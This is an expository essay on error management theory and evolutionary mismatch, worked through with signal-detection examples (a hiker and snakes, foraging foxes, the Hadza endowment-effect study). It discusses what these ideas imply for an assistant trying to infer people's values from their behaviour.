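If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the hiker should jump only when a snake is more likely than not. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the hiker should jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The harm of a mistake here is how much worse it is than the right act in the same situation. For a miss, that is how much worse it is to step on a snake than to jump away from one.

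The calculation comes from signal detection theory, which deals with how to decide whether a noisy reading contains a real signal. Haselton and Nettle apply it to evolution in *The Paranoid Optimist* by counting effects on reproduction instead of correct answers. In their example, one long object in ten is a snake. If missing a snake does 50 times as much harm as fleeing from a stick, an animal should retreat even on evidence that is more than five times as likely to come from a stick. But if snakes are rare and hardly dangerous, the animal should ignore some objects that look more like snakes than sticks. The theory can also favour boldness, because anyone with a lot to gain and little to lose should try even when they will probably fail.

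### One alarm in full

Suppose that 1 in 20 long objects on the trail is a snake, and that x measures how snake-like an object looks to the hiker. x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 for harmless objects and 2 for snakes, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The curves overlap, so some harmless objects look more snake-like than some snakes do. A false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 50.

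With these curves, an impression x is exp(2x − 2) times as likely to come from a snake as from a harmless object. The odds of a snake are 1 to 19 before the hiker looks, and multiplying the two gives the odds afterwards. The hiker should jump when those odds are better than 1 to 50:

(1/19) · exp(2x − 2) > 1/50

This gives a cut-off of x = 1 + ½ ln(19/50), or about 0.52. A hiker who only wanted to be right as often as possible would react only when a snake was more likely than not, which gives a cut-off of 1 + ½ ln 19, or about 2.47. The table compares these rules with two simpler ones over 1,000 objects, 50 of which are snakes. The costs come from unrounded figures.

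| Rule | Snakes avoided | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never jump | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Jump above 2.47 (most accurate) | 16 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 1,710 |
| Always jump | 50 | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Jump above 0.52 (cheapest) | 47 | 3 | 288 | 291 | 460 |

Under the rule with the lowest average loss, about 86 per cent of the hiker's jumps are false alarms. The hiker makes 0.29 errors per object, about seven times the 0.04 under the most accurate rule. Yet the average loss per object is 0.46, about a quarter of the 1.71 under the most accurate rule, because a hiker who follows the most accurate rule walks on towards two in every three snakes. Even jumping at every object would give a lower average loss than that.

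Nesse gives a more extreme example in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*. An animal uses 300 kilocalories when it flees in panic, and loses 300,000 on average if it stays put and is attacked. If fleeing gives complete protection, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 0.001. The formula above gives the same threshold. Fleeing from a real predator also uses 300 kilocalories, so the extra loss from a miss is 299,700, and 300 / (300 + 299,700) is 0.001. Nesse, who recalls not believing the calculations at first, concludes that out of 1,000 flights at this threshold, 999 would be false alarms.

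That figure applies only to noises exactly at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from a predator, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all flights. Nesse also works through examples in which the bell curves for dangerous and harmless cues overlap, keeping the same ratio between the harm of a missed danger and the harm of a false alarm. If half of all cues come from real danger, 50 per cent of responses are false alarms. If only a tenth do, the share rises to 89 per cent, or 65 per cent when the two kinds of cue are easier to tell apart. Nesse (2018) notes in *The smoke detector principle* that better information can reduce false alarms without making anyone less safe. An assistant that could recognise ropes at a distance would therefore save the hiker many jumps without making the hiker less careful about snakes.

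### Evidence from hearing and speed dating

The calculations show what selection could have favoured, but not whether it did. Some of the clearest evidence comes from hearing. Haselton and Nettle describe experiments by Neuhoff and colleagues in which loudspeakers moved along cables. Listeners judged sounds growing louder to be moving faster than matched sounds growing quieter, and to be closer when the distance was the same. Getting ready too early for an approaching object does little harm, whereas getting ready too late could mean being hit. A general difficulty in judging moving sounds would not explain this difference between approaching and receding sounds. However, the experiments measured what people heard, and the consequences of such errors for their ancestors are an inference.

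A better-known example is more doubtful. In 2000, Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed that men overestimate women's sexual interest because male ancestors lost more offspring by missing a chance to mate than by being rejected. Samara, Roth and Kret (2021), in *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness*, refer to almost half a century of research that found this overestimate. But the overestimate may not need an explanation specific to men.

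In *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest*, Lee, Sidari and colleagues (2020) arranged 3,850 three-minute speed dates among 1,226 heterosexual students. After each date, both people rated their own sexual interest and guessed the other person's, on scales from 1 to 7. For the same level of actual interest, men's guesses were 0.44 points higher than women's. This gap fell to 0.03 once the researchers controlled for the guessers' own interest, openness to casual sex and ratings of their own attractiveness. Men were more often interested in their partners, and people of both sexes tended to think their interest was returned. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Just Not That Into You*, Lee and colleagues suggest that the bias may just come from people assuming that others think as they do. Selection could still have worked through that assumption, or through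 men's greater openness to casual sex, but a separate male bias in reading women is no longer needed to explain the data.

Later research raises further doubts about whether men overestimate women's sexual interest. Dolan (2021), in *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought*, describes a study that found no such overestimation and suggested that flawed methods had produced it in earlier work. Obrecht and Agrillo (2026), in *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age*, note that many studies have replicated the effect, including some outside the West, but that men in long-term relationships tend to underestimate interest. They add that women may underreport their interest. If so, some men who seem to overestimate it are right, because researchers treat women's reports as the correct answer. Participants in the 83 studies they reviewed were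 22.9 years old on average, and Obrecht and Agrillo found no attempt to replicate the effect in people over 40. An assistant therefore should not assume that a male user is making this error, especially if he is over 40 and in a long-term relationship.

### A biased belief, a cautious threshold and a preference

A man in a bar approaches every woman there, and they all turn him down. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) points out that he may be overestimating his chances, or he may know how poor they are and consider a missed opportunity much worse than a rejection. He might also just enjoy approaching people. The hiker's jump has the same three possible explanations, and an assistant could try to tell them apart with two tests.

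| What produces the jump | Even-money bet on what the object is | After the assistant identifies a rope |
|---|---|---|
| Biased belief: the hiker puts the chance of a snake at 60% | Bets on a snake | Walks on |
| Cautious threshold: the hiker puts it at 3% and jumps at anything above 2% | Bets on a rope | Walks on |
| Preference: the hiker can see that it is a rope and dislikes ropes | Bets on a rope | Keeps away |

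The right help depends on which explanation is correct. A hiker with a biased belief needs to know how rare snakes are, while one with a cautious threshold already knows and may not need any help. One who dislikes ropes may want a different route. The tests are useful, but they assume that the hiker bets to win and believes the assistant. We cannot derive these assumptions about the planner from behaviour alone.

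If a cautious threshold is enough to produce the right act, it isn't obvious why selection would distort beliefs. Jefferson (2017), in *Born to be Biased?*, considers someone who thinks they have a 40 per cent chance of success when the real chance is 20 per cent. If success is valuable enough and failure does little enough harm, trying is the right choice even at 20 per cent, so the person doesn't need to overestimate their chances. Johnson and colleagues reply that people and animals often cannot keep track of the true probabilities or of how much harm each error would do. A distorted belief may also have been faster to use, needed less energy or been easier to evolve from existing parts of the brain. These reasons are plausible, but they don't show that selection did distort beliefs.

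Jefferson also points out that many optimistic beliefs do not lead to any particular act. Someone who thinks they are unlikely to be mugged may be avoiding certain streets or taking no precautions at all. But seeing a snake leads directly to a retreat, so the consequences of each error are much clearer. This makes the theory a better guide for an assistant when it is assessing a reaction like jumping back from a snake than when it is assessing general optimism.

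Efferson and colleagues built a model to see how much behaviour is affected by biased beliefs, and how much by one mistake being worse than the other. The world is in one of two states, such as snake or stick. People receive private clues, see what others have chosen, and revise their beliefs by the standard rules of probability. In some versions, a bias makes people unknowingly misread clues in favour of the snake. Even without this bias, making one mistake worse than the other had a strong effect on behaviour. In some simulations, most people acted as if there were a snake while believing there probably wasn't one. Only a strong bias moved beliefs steadily away from the truth. With a weaker bias, beliefs usually still moved towards the truth but didn't become fully accurate.

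They then ran an experiment in Zurich in which 670 people guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. Red had a one-in-three chance, and each player received a private clue that was right 60 per cent of the time. In some sessions, a wrong guess left the player 6 Swiss francs worse off than a right one, whichever colour was correct. In others, the difference was 12 francs if the state was red and 6 if it was blue. By the formula, a player should guess red when its probability is above 1/2 in the first case and above 6 / (6 + 12), or 1/3, in the second. A red clue raises the probability of red from 33 to 43 per cent, so a player who relied on it should guess blue when the stakes were equal and red when they were unequal. The share of red guesses was 16.9 per cent with equal stakes and 58.8 per cent with unequal stakes. With unequal stakes, players were wrong more often when the state was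 blue, which was more common, and less often when it was red, when a mistake cost more.

In half of the treatments, the experimenters also tried to trigger a supposed evolved tendency to suspect hidden agents, by describing the gains and losses in the red state as rewards and punishments from "we". This wording had no detectable effect, but it may have been too weak to trigger the tendency, so the experiment does not show that people lack it. The experiment does show that present-day costs can produce the kind of lopsided errors that researchers often attribute to evolved biases.

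When the stakes were unequal and players could see earlier guesses, some groups settled mostly on red and others mostly on blue, because early guesses influenced later ones. So if an assistant finds that everyone in a village avoids a certain plant, the agreement may come from what a few people happened to do first.

### Whether people inherit these biases or learn them

Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, accepts that selection shaped the mind to handle errors that differ in how much harm they do, but argues that people inherit an ability to adjust how much evidence they demand. They learn from experience and from others when to demand more or less. Fox allows that people may inherit biases in perception, like the one for approaching sounds, and in emotional reactions such as disgust. The disagreement is about beliefs people cannot check with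 their senses, such as whether a man is being honest.

One of Fox's examples is women's tendency, early in courtship, to doubt that men will commit to them. Error management theorists explain this by the serious consequences that pregnancy without support had for female ancestors. Fox answers that women today can learn about these consequences for themselves. The studies Fox cites did not find the bias in women past the menopause or in women with a strong interest in a committed relationship, and both groups plausibly weigh the consequences differently from other women. These findings fit learning well, but they also fit an inherited bias that varies with age and circumstances. Fox's main test is whether someone has plausibly learned about the consequences, and almost any familiar risk would pass it easily.

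The disagreement matters for value learning. If a woman learned to doubt men's promises after a friend's partner left, her caution reflects how much she thinks being left would harm her. An inherited doubt instead reflects how much being left harmed her ancestors, and she may weigh that harm differently.

### When more danger calls for less caution

When a decision recurs, it can be better to be less easily alarmed where danger is more common, although the formula seems to imply the opposite. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a model of a foraging animal. The animal uses one unit of energy in each period and gains two if it forages. It dies if its energy runs out or if it forages while a predator is near, and it must build up ten units before it can reproduce. In this model, as predators become more common, the animal should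 need a stronger sign of danger before it flees.

If the animal flees, it still has to find food later, when the danger will be just as great. If predators are rare, it can flee from doubtful noises and still eat enough, but if they are common it would starve. The formula still applies to each decision, but the harm from each error now depends on how common danger is. In a dangerous world, a lost meal is harder to make up, and the animal loses less by dying because its future is poorer. When danger will soon pass, it makes sense to hide, and the usual prediction holds again. The model is theoretical, although Trimmer and colleagues cite a study in which fish that had lived with high risk reacted less to signs of danger.

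This can reverse what an observer should infer. An animal that startles easily may consider its surroundings fairly safe, while one that hardly reacts may feel in constant danger. Similarly, a delivery rider who goes out on icy roads every day may be very afraid of falling but have rent to pay in a month when ice is forecast throughout. An assistant that watched only the riding might think the rider doesn't care about falling, and would get both the rider's beliefs and wishes wrong.

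### Foxes that stop digging

A rule that is the best possible on average can still work badly for some of the people who follow it. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) illustrates this with foxes that dig up burrows. Each burrow holds either a rabbit, worth 1 to the fox, or a badger, worth −1. In good places a quarter of burrows hold badgers, and in bad places three-quarters do. A fox doesn't know at first which kind of place it lives in, and it can learn what a burrow holds only by digging.

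Each badger triples the odds that the place is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. One fox in the paper finds a badger, a rabbit and then two more badgers. After the first badger, the chance that the place is bad is 75 per cent, but the fox digs again because a good place would benefit it for a long time. After the fourth burrow the chance is 90 per cent, so the fox gives up and will never learn whether the place was good.

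Meacham and Bergstrom calculated the best learning rule and applied it to a whole population of foxes. After 20 burrows, 11.1 per cent of the foxes in good places wrongly believed their place was probably bad, but only 0.2 per cent of those in bad places made the opposite mistake. This is because foxes that are too cautious stop digging and so stop learning, while those that are too bold keep digging and soon discover their error. When foxes could also listen at the burrow before they dug, the figures were 8.8 and 4.5 per cent. A more optimistic rule would help the unlucky foxes, but foxes would do worse on average.

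The smoke alarm principle explains why everyone has false alarms, while Meacham and Bergstrom's model explains how a minority can come to have far too many. Suppose a hiker met two vipers in their first month and has avoided long grass ever since. An assistant might see this as a stable preference. The hiker might even have learned in a reasonable way, but they would still be missing good walks because of bad luck. Meacham and Bergstrom note that exposure therapy, in which people face what they fear, gives such a person the experience they have stopped getting. Their model leaves out fears that come true because people are afraid, as when a student fails an exam because of nerves.

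### What a false alarm tells a value learner

A learner that knows about error management can interpret jumps at ropes as evidence of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, instead of as a dislike of ropes. If the hiker jumps whenever the chance of a snake is above 2 per cent, rearranging the formula gives

C(miss) / C(false alarm) = (1 − 0.02) / 0.02 = 49

This ratio is useful near real snakes because it means the hiker will put up with a lot of inconvenience to avoid a small chance of a bite.

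However, to infer this ratio correctly, the learner needs a good estimate of how common the hiker thinks snakes are. In the worked example, the hiker jumps at any impression above 0.52. If the hiker knows that 1 object in 20 is a snake, this cut-off implies that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If the hiker thinks that half of them are snakes, the same cut-off implies a ratio of only about 2.6. The hiker would jump at the same impressions in both cases, so the assistant would have to learn what the hiker believes from something other than the jumps.

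Even an accurate ratio may not match how the hiker would weigh the two errors. If the hiker inherited the rule, the ratio reflects how each error affected ancestors' reproduction. Snakebites are painful as well as bad for reproduction, so in this case the hiker would probably agree about which error is worse, though perhaps not about how much worse.

In other cases the inherited ratio could be a very bad guide. If Haselton and Buss are right, men's bias toward assuming women are sexually interested in them spread because of its effects on men's reproduction. But women suffer much of the harm when a man wrongly assumes interest, and Obrecht and Agrillo describe the bias as a risk factor for sexual coercion. An assistant that worked out the ratio correctly and used it to advise a man would leave out most of the harm.

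### Treating biases as optimal for ancestral conditions

Armstrong and Mindermann raised and rejected a more ambitious use of evolutionary history, which was to treat biases as optimal for ancestral environments. This would supply the missing information about the planner by assuming that people's apparent mistakes were the best choices available in those environments, given the limits on how much a brain can compute. They objected that people's goals are not the same as evolutionary fitness, and they thought the proposal would be extremely hard to carry out.

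The worked example shows the practical difficulty. Suppose a researcher knows everything except how harmful a snakebite was to our ancestors. If a miss was 5 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is 1.67, and the hiker should jump at about 5 per cent of harmless objects. If it was 500 times as bad, the cut-off is −0.64, and the hiker should jump at about 74 per cent of them. A tenfold error in either direction therefore makes the prediction nearly useless. The real uncertainty is larger, because the researcher would also have to estimate how common snakes were and how easily people could recognise them. Haselton and Nettle call their figure for the frequency of snakes arbitrary, and Nesse could not find actual data on the cues that biological alarms detect. A researcher who chose the missing numbers to fit the behaviour could make almost any jump look optimal.

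Many biases may also have nothing to do with one error being worse than another. *Adaptive rationality* (Haselton, Bryant and colleagues, 2009) treats error management as one of three explanations for apparent biases. Other biases come from shortcuts that save time or information, and some appear only because an experiment presents a problem in an unnatural form or judges the answers by a questionable standard. A model that explained every bias by which error was worse for our ancestors would get these other two kinds wrong.

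The objection about goals refutes the strongest version of the proposal, in which the learner assumes that people were trying to reproduce and only lacked the time or information to do it better. Such a learner would interpret a couple's use of contraception as a mistake and try to help them have more children.

A weaker version avoids this problem by using evolutionary history only to predict errors, leaving the learner to find out separately what the person wants. It would predict that the hiker is startled by ropes too often, without assuming that the hiker wants descendants. This use of the theory is reasonable, but the objection still has some force because the threshold may partly reflect what the person wants. Suppose a man asks someone out whenever he thinks the chance of a yes is above 5 per cent. This implies that a missed chance is 19 times as bad as a refusal. That is useful evidence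 of what he wants if he set the threshold himself, but if he inherited it, he may hate being refused and think a missed chance only three times as bad. He would then be happier waiting for a chance above 25 per cent.

The assistant cannot tell which is true from how often he asks. Error management theory gives it a reason to suspect that he asks too often, but the theory can't supply the 25 per cent, which depends on how he feels about refusals and missed chances. The assistant would have to ask him, preferably when he isn't going out that evening. It would also have to consider the people he asks, because his threshold doesn't include the burden on them.

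## Evolutionary mismatch: when the environment of a heuristic has changed

An inherited threshold can also be out of date. Antivenom has made many snakebites less deadly, and many people now live where there are no dangerous snakes. But a change in the environment does not by itself show whether a rule now works badly, or for whom, so an apparent evolutionary mismatch is not enough reason to treat the rule as a bias to correct.

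### What a claim of mismatch must show

*Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines mismatch as a case where a trait evolved in one environment and, in a second, does harm that it did not do in the first. *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) applies the idea to psychology. An evolved mechanism takes certain cues from the environment, applies a decision rule to them and produces behaviour. Mismatch arises when the environment changes faster than selection can adjust the mechanism.

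To show that a heuristic is mismatched in a way that matters to its user, a researcher needs evidence of four things:

1. the cue that the heuristic responds to;
2. the benefit that responding to this cue once brought;
3. a change in the environment, either in the cue or in what the response leads to;
4. harm that the heuristic does now because of that change.

Lloyd and colleagues describe a case with good evidence for all four. Some insects that breed in water find it by the polarised light its surface reflects, which leads them to a place where their eggs can develop. Solar panels reflect such light even more strongly than water does. In experiments by Horváth and colleagues, the insects preferred the panels and laid their eggs on them, where the eggs cannot survive. Adding white borders made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects, which is further evidence that polarised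 light was the cue.

Human cases are rarely so clear. Lloyd and colleagues point out that for atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, it isn't obvious which trait a mismatch hypothesis should be about. The disease may hardly have existed among early humans, so the trait would have to be some older feature of digestion or appetite that now causes it. The change in the environment is usually the easiest part to establish. According to Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, people in Canada, the United States, New Zealand and Britain spend about 93 per cent of the day indoors. Our ancestors did not, but we can't infer from this figure which of our rules of thumb now fail indoors.

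Researchers disagree about the fourth requirement, harm. Li and colleagues hold that a change in the cues can be enough for a mismatch even if it does no harm, while Lloyd and colleagues reserve the word for harmful cases. An assistant doesn't need to settle this, because it has nothing to correct when a mismatch is harmless. But harm alone isn't enough to show a mismatch. Li and colleagues note that distress such as anxiety can come from a mechanism that is working properly, just as a well-set smoke detector sometimes gives false alarms.

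### Harm to reproduction and harm to the person

"Harm" can mean fewer descendants or something the person would count as a loss. Li and colleagues treat the two separately and give an example of each combination.

| Effect on reproduction | Undesirable for individuals | Desirable for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | Eating large amounts of processed sugar | Birth control for people who do not want children |
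| Raises it | Favouring relatives over better-qualified people in a business | Internet dating for people whom many others find attractive |

An assistant acting for a person has a reason to step in only when a rule harms that person by that person's own standards. The table also shows that harm to reproduction is a poor guide to such harm, because a novel environment can make a rule better for reproduction and worse for people. In the family business example, an owner who promotes a nephew may be delighted with the result, while Li and colleagues report that employees from outside the family feel the injustice. The owner's assistant would not discover this harm by asking the owner.

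Contraception is the best test of the distinction because it meets all four requirements for a reproductive mismatch more clearly than most examples. Sexual desire responds to a partner, it used to lead to children, reliable contraception has broken that link, and people who use it have fewer descendants as a result. If mismatch were enough reason to correct someone, an assistant should discourage people from using contraception. But people use contraception to break that link, and most of them would regard its failure as the harm.

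The pill may also have effects that users did not choose. Li and colleagues cite studies in which women on the pill were more jealous of their partners and had different preferences in men. These are correlations, and women who take the pill may differ from other women in many ways. If the pill does cause these changes, a user might well want to know, for reasons unrelated to how many descendants she leaves.

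*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) lists ultralow fertility alongside obesity, chronic anxiety and loneliness as problems that mismatch can explain. But low fertility may not be a problem for an individual. A couple who wanted no children and a couple who wanted two but kept putting it off both lower the birth rate, but only the second couple has lost something by its own standards. Li and colleagues suggest that crowding could cause such delays. Modern populations can be up to 100,000 times as dense as ancestral ones, and crowding may act as a cue that resources are scarce, which leads people to delay marriage and children. If that is right, someone might delay because of a false impression of scarcity and regret it later. An assistant would need to hear about that regret, because it can't be inferred from the birth rate.

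*Be fruitful and multiply* (Morris, 2019) examines the gap between fitness and health. The philosopher Rick Morris suggests using mismatch as a heuristic to narrow the search for treatments, on the grounds that environments damage health and fitness in structurally similar ways. Mismatch can play a similarly modest role in value learning by helping an assistant choose which of its user's habits to ask about, while leaving it to the user to say whether a habit does any harm.

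### The alarm after the change

How large must a change be before an old rule becomes a bad one? Suppose that 1 object in 20 on the hiker's trail is still a snake, and that snakes and harmless objects look as similar as before, but a clinic with antivenom has opened nearby. A miss used to do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, and now it does c times as much, where c is less than 50.

For each object on the trail, the old rule produces 0.288 false alarms and 0.0034 misses on average. The most accurate rule produces 0.006 false alarms and 0.034 misses. With a false alarm counting as 1, the average costs are

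old rule: 0.288 + 0.0034c

most accurate rule: 0.006 + 0.034c

If a miss is now no worse than a false alarm, c is 1, and the old rule's average loss is 0.29 per object, about seven times the alternative's 0.04. The two rules do equally well when c is about 9, and above that the old rule does better. The last column of the table gives the average loss for a rule with its cut-off reset to suit the new ratio.

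| Harm of a miss, in false alarms | Old rule | Most accurate rule | Reset rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.46 | 1.71 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Even when the harm of a miss falls fivefold, from 50 to 10, the old rule still does better than the most accurate one, so it would be a mistake to tell the hiker to react only when a snake is more likely than not. But a hiker who became somewhat less jumpy than the old rule requires could cut the overall harm by a third. The old rule is partly mismatched, and how far to adjust it depends on how much the harm of a miss has changed.

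In biology, *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (Pollack, Munson and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach. It uses signal detection theory to predict which animals will make mistakes in novel conditions, and whether the mismatch will be moderate or severe. In the model, an animal can approach something, avoid it or ignore it.

Here c should measure harm as the hiker sees it. Even with a clinic nearby, a bite means pain, a frightening journey and perhaps a lasting injury. Most hikers would probably accept ten startled jumps to avoid one bite, so the old reflex still serves them better than the most accurate rule. Antivenom has changed the environment a great deal, but the reflex is still not clearly a fault.

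### Sugar and fat

The liking for sweet food is the usual example of human mismatch, and the evidence about its origin is fairly good. Li and colleagues state the rule as "prefer and eat the sweetest-tasting things". In ancestral environments, this would have led people to fruit, yams and honey, which supply energy and nutrients. Like the solar panel, sweets and soft drinks now provide a stronger cue without the benefit, since they taste sweeter than any of these foods and contain much less that the body needs.

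People who still hunt and gather also like sweet things, so supermarkets did not create the taste. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Hadza of northern Tanzania collect honey, are often hungry and regularly ask visiting researchers for sweet food. The most direct test of whether the taste was beneficial in the past is impossible because, as Lloyd and colleagues observe, nobody can produce a human who dislikes sugar and fat and see how they fare in an ancestral environment.

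The harm is harder to trace to the taste. Li and colleagues link large amounts of sugar to diabetes because the body did not evolve to process such amounts repeatedly. The evidence on fat is less specific. Lloyd and colleagues report that nearly everyone on a modern Western diet has some fatty deposits in their blood vessels, and that a Westerner with unusually few would have unusually many for someone in the Trobriand Islands in Melanesia. However, they leave open whether the cause is too much fat and carbohydrate, particular compounds in grain or milk, or changes in gut bacteria. The islanders also differ from Westerners in many ways besides diet.

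*Physical activity and cardiometabolic health across an extreme lifestyle gradient* notes that people often credit exercise for the good health of subsistence societies, but that some findings cast doubt on it as a main reason for their low obesity rates. In *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health*, Watowich, Arner and colleagues (2026) point to the built environment in two Indigenous groups whose way of life is changing fast. An assistant would therefore probably be wrong to blame all of a user's poor health on a taste for sugar.

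Li and colleagues class heavy sugar consumption as undesirable for individuals, but they offer no survey of what the people who eat it want. The ways people restrain themselves provide indirect evidence. Lloyd and colleagues mention people who use artificial sweeteners, keep tempting food out of the house, or eat before shopping so that they buy less. These habits make little sense for someone content with how much they eat, and they are better evidence of a wish to eat less than a doctor's opinion would be.

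Someone who keeps biscuits out of the house may still look forward to a friend's birthday cake, so keeping them out is not evidence of a wish to stop liking sugar. Evans observed that people ask for healthy food when relaxed and greasy food under stress, so what they say they want depends on when the assistant asks. For many users, the amount of sugar they eat probably does meet all four requirements, with the harm measured by their own aims, but the liking itself is something they still enjoy.

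### The endowment effect among the Hadza

People tend to value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. For example, students who owned a coffee mug wanted more than twice as much for it as other students would give up to get one. One possible evolutionary explanation is that trading was risky when nobody enforced bargains. A person who handed over food in the hope of something better could end up with nothing, so a reluctance to trade would have been useful. If so, the effect might be an old rule that is no longer useful in shops that give receipts and refunds.

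Apicella and colleagues tested whether the effect is universal among hunter-gatherers by studying the Hadza, who live in small camps around Lake Eyasi and share almost all their food. Some camps are near the village of Mangola, where safari companies bring tourists. In the high season, about one car of tourists a week came there in 1995, and 10 to 20 by 2010. The Hadza in this area sell bows and arrows and buy food and other goods in the village. Other camps are so hard to find that visitors can spend days looking for them.

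The researchers tested 91 adults, 46 from near Mangola and 45 from the isolated camps. Each person received one of two kinds of biscuits and could exchange it for the other, then did the same with two lighters. Because the items were assigned at random, about half the people should have received the one they liked less and traded it. If fewer traded, it would mean that people were keeping items because they owned them.

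| Group | People | Share of items traded | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated camps | 45 | 53% | 43–64% |
| Camps near Mangola | 46 | 25% | 16–34% |

The isolated Hadza showed no sign of the endowment effect, while those near the village clearly showed it. For comparison, only about a tenth of participants in an earlier experiment with mugs and chocolate bars agreed to trade.

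Apicella and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that a person holding a gift may find it awkward to give it back. The items were among the parting gifts that the researchers gave on their last day in a camp (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013, *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*). To test this explanation, the researcher in one version left both items on the ground, tossed a coin to decide which one belonged to the participant, and handed nothing over until the participant had chosen. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 32 to 21 percentage points but did not disappear.

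People who were more attached to their possessions might have moved towards the village. But only 3.8 per cent of social ties linked the camps near Mangola with those across the lake, which suggests that few people had moved between them. Familiarity with the goods might also have affected trading, but then trading should have varied with distance from the village even among the isolated camps, and it did not.

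The comparison still rests on a few camps, only three of them near the village, so other differences between the two areas could have contributed to the result. Apicella and colleagues also stress that they cannot say which part of the new way of life matters, because the Hadza near Mangola had been exposed to markets, new goods, paid work and Western visitors all at once.

The study is strong evidence against the simple version of the evolutionary explanation, in which everyone inherits the effect and shows it everywhere. At least two other explanations remain possible. Capuchin monkeys have shown the effect in trading experiments, and Apicella and colleagues suggest that it may be an ancient trait that the customs of hunter-gatherers suppress. Alternatively, trading itself may bring out the effect in both monkeys and people, since the monkeys first had to learn to exchange tokens in a laboratory.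 If so, the effect may not come from an old rule that works badly in modern markets.

Treating the isolated Hadza as the standard of correct valuation would also be wrong. If one of them has two knives, others will ask for the spare, so the owner has little reason to become attached to it, whereas a student who takes a mug home can expect to keep it. Each response may suit the conditions it occurs in, and an assistant cannot use the study to judge whether $7.12 is too much to ask for a mug.

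### Impatience

Li and colleagues mention a proposal that discounting the future, or giving less weight to later rewards, is one of several basic tendencies that humans evolved. Whether this tendency is a fault, as people often say, depends partly on how likely the later reward is to arrive.

Suppose a worker can have £100 today or £110 next month, and the employer fails to pay one month in eight. The later payment is worth £110 × 7/8, or about £96 on average, so taking the £100 is sensible even for someone who cares about next month as much as today. An assistant that knew the amounts but not how often the employer fails to pay would record the choice as impatience.

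Uncertainty about the danger can even produce the hyperbolic formula that Evans and colleagues used for people who give in to temptation. Suppose that a promised reward has a constant risk λ of being lost in each unit of time. The chance that it survives a delay of d is exp(−λd). If the person doesn't know λ but gives each possible value a probability that falls off exponentially, with a mean of k, the average chance of survival is

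∫ exp(−λd) · (1/k) · exp(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kd)

with the integral running over all positive values of λ. A perfectly patient person would therefore value a reward exactly as the formula for temptation prescribes.

The two explanations predict different choices once the person has waited. Both predict that, with k at 0.2 per day, a person offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days will at first prefer the $110. If the promise is still good on day 30, the person has learned that the risk is probably low, and their average estimate of it has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.03 per day. The $110 due the next day is then worth about $107, so a person who was only worried about losing the money would still wait. Someone who takes the $100 on day 30 either has failed to learn from the past month or is responding to something other than the risk. A change of mind without any new danger is therefore better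 evidence of a fault than steep discounting, which can be a fair response to insecurity.

Experiments confirm that people adjust their patience to how reliable others are. In 2013, Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin offered 28 young children one marshmallow immediately or two if they waited 15 minutes. Beforehand, an adult had promised each child better art supplies and then better stickers, and had either delivered both or come back each time with only an apology. The children who had received what they were promised waited about 12 minutes on average, and the others about 3. The sample was small and the delay was short. An observer who saw only the second group might have concluded that these children lacked self-control.

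Hadza adults have similar reasons not to wait. Apicella and colleagues report that the Hadza do not store food and that camp members share it almost equally. Someone who put meat aside for next week would probably lose it to hungry neighbours, so saving would bring little reward whatever the person's character.

Conditions in childhood might also set a level of patience that no longer suits an adult. *Two Different Mismatches* separates this developmental mismatch, between a person's childhood and adult surroundings, from evolutionary mismatch. Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, likewise find several forms of mismatch in researchers' models. Lloyd and colleagues give an example from metabolism. During a seven-month famine in the Netherlands in the Second World War, some unborn children seem to have developed a metabolism suited to scarce food. They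 grew up with plenty of food and had more diet-related disease than people born earlier or later.

If patience works in a similar way, someone who grew up among broken promises may still refuse to wait after finding a secure job. This is an analogy, and the famine is not evidence that patience works this way. The analogy does show that an assistant would need to know how secure its user was as a child and how secure the user is now, neither of which depends on conditions in the Stone Age.

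### Whether these accounts can be tested

The explanation for the reluctance to trade was easy to invent. In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised their colleagues for accepting such explanations because they sounded plausible. Gould compared them to Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, in which the elephant gets its trunk because a crocodile pulls its nose. Such doubts persist, and *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 111 academics in which average agreement that evolutionary psychology's theories are unfalsifiable was 2.89 on a five-point scale, close to the middle.

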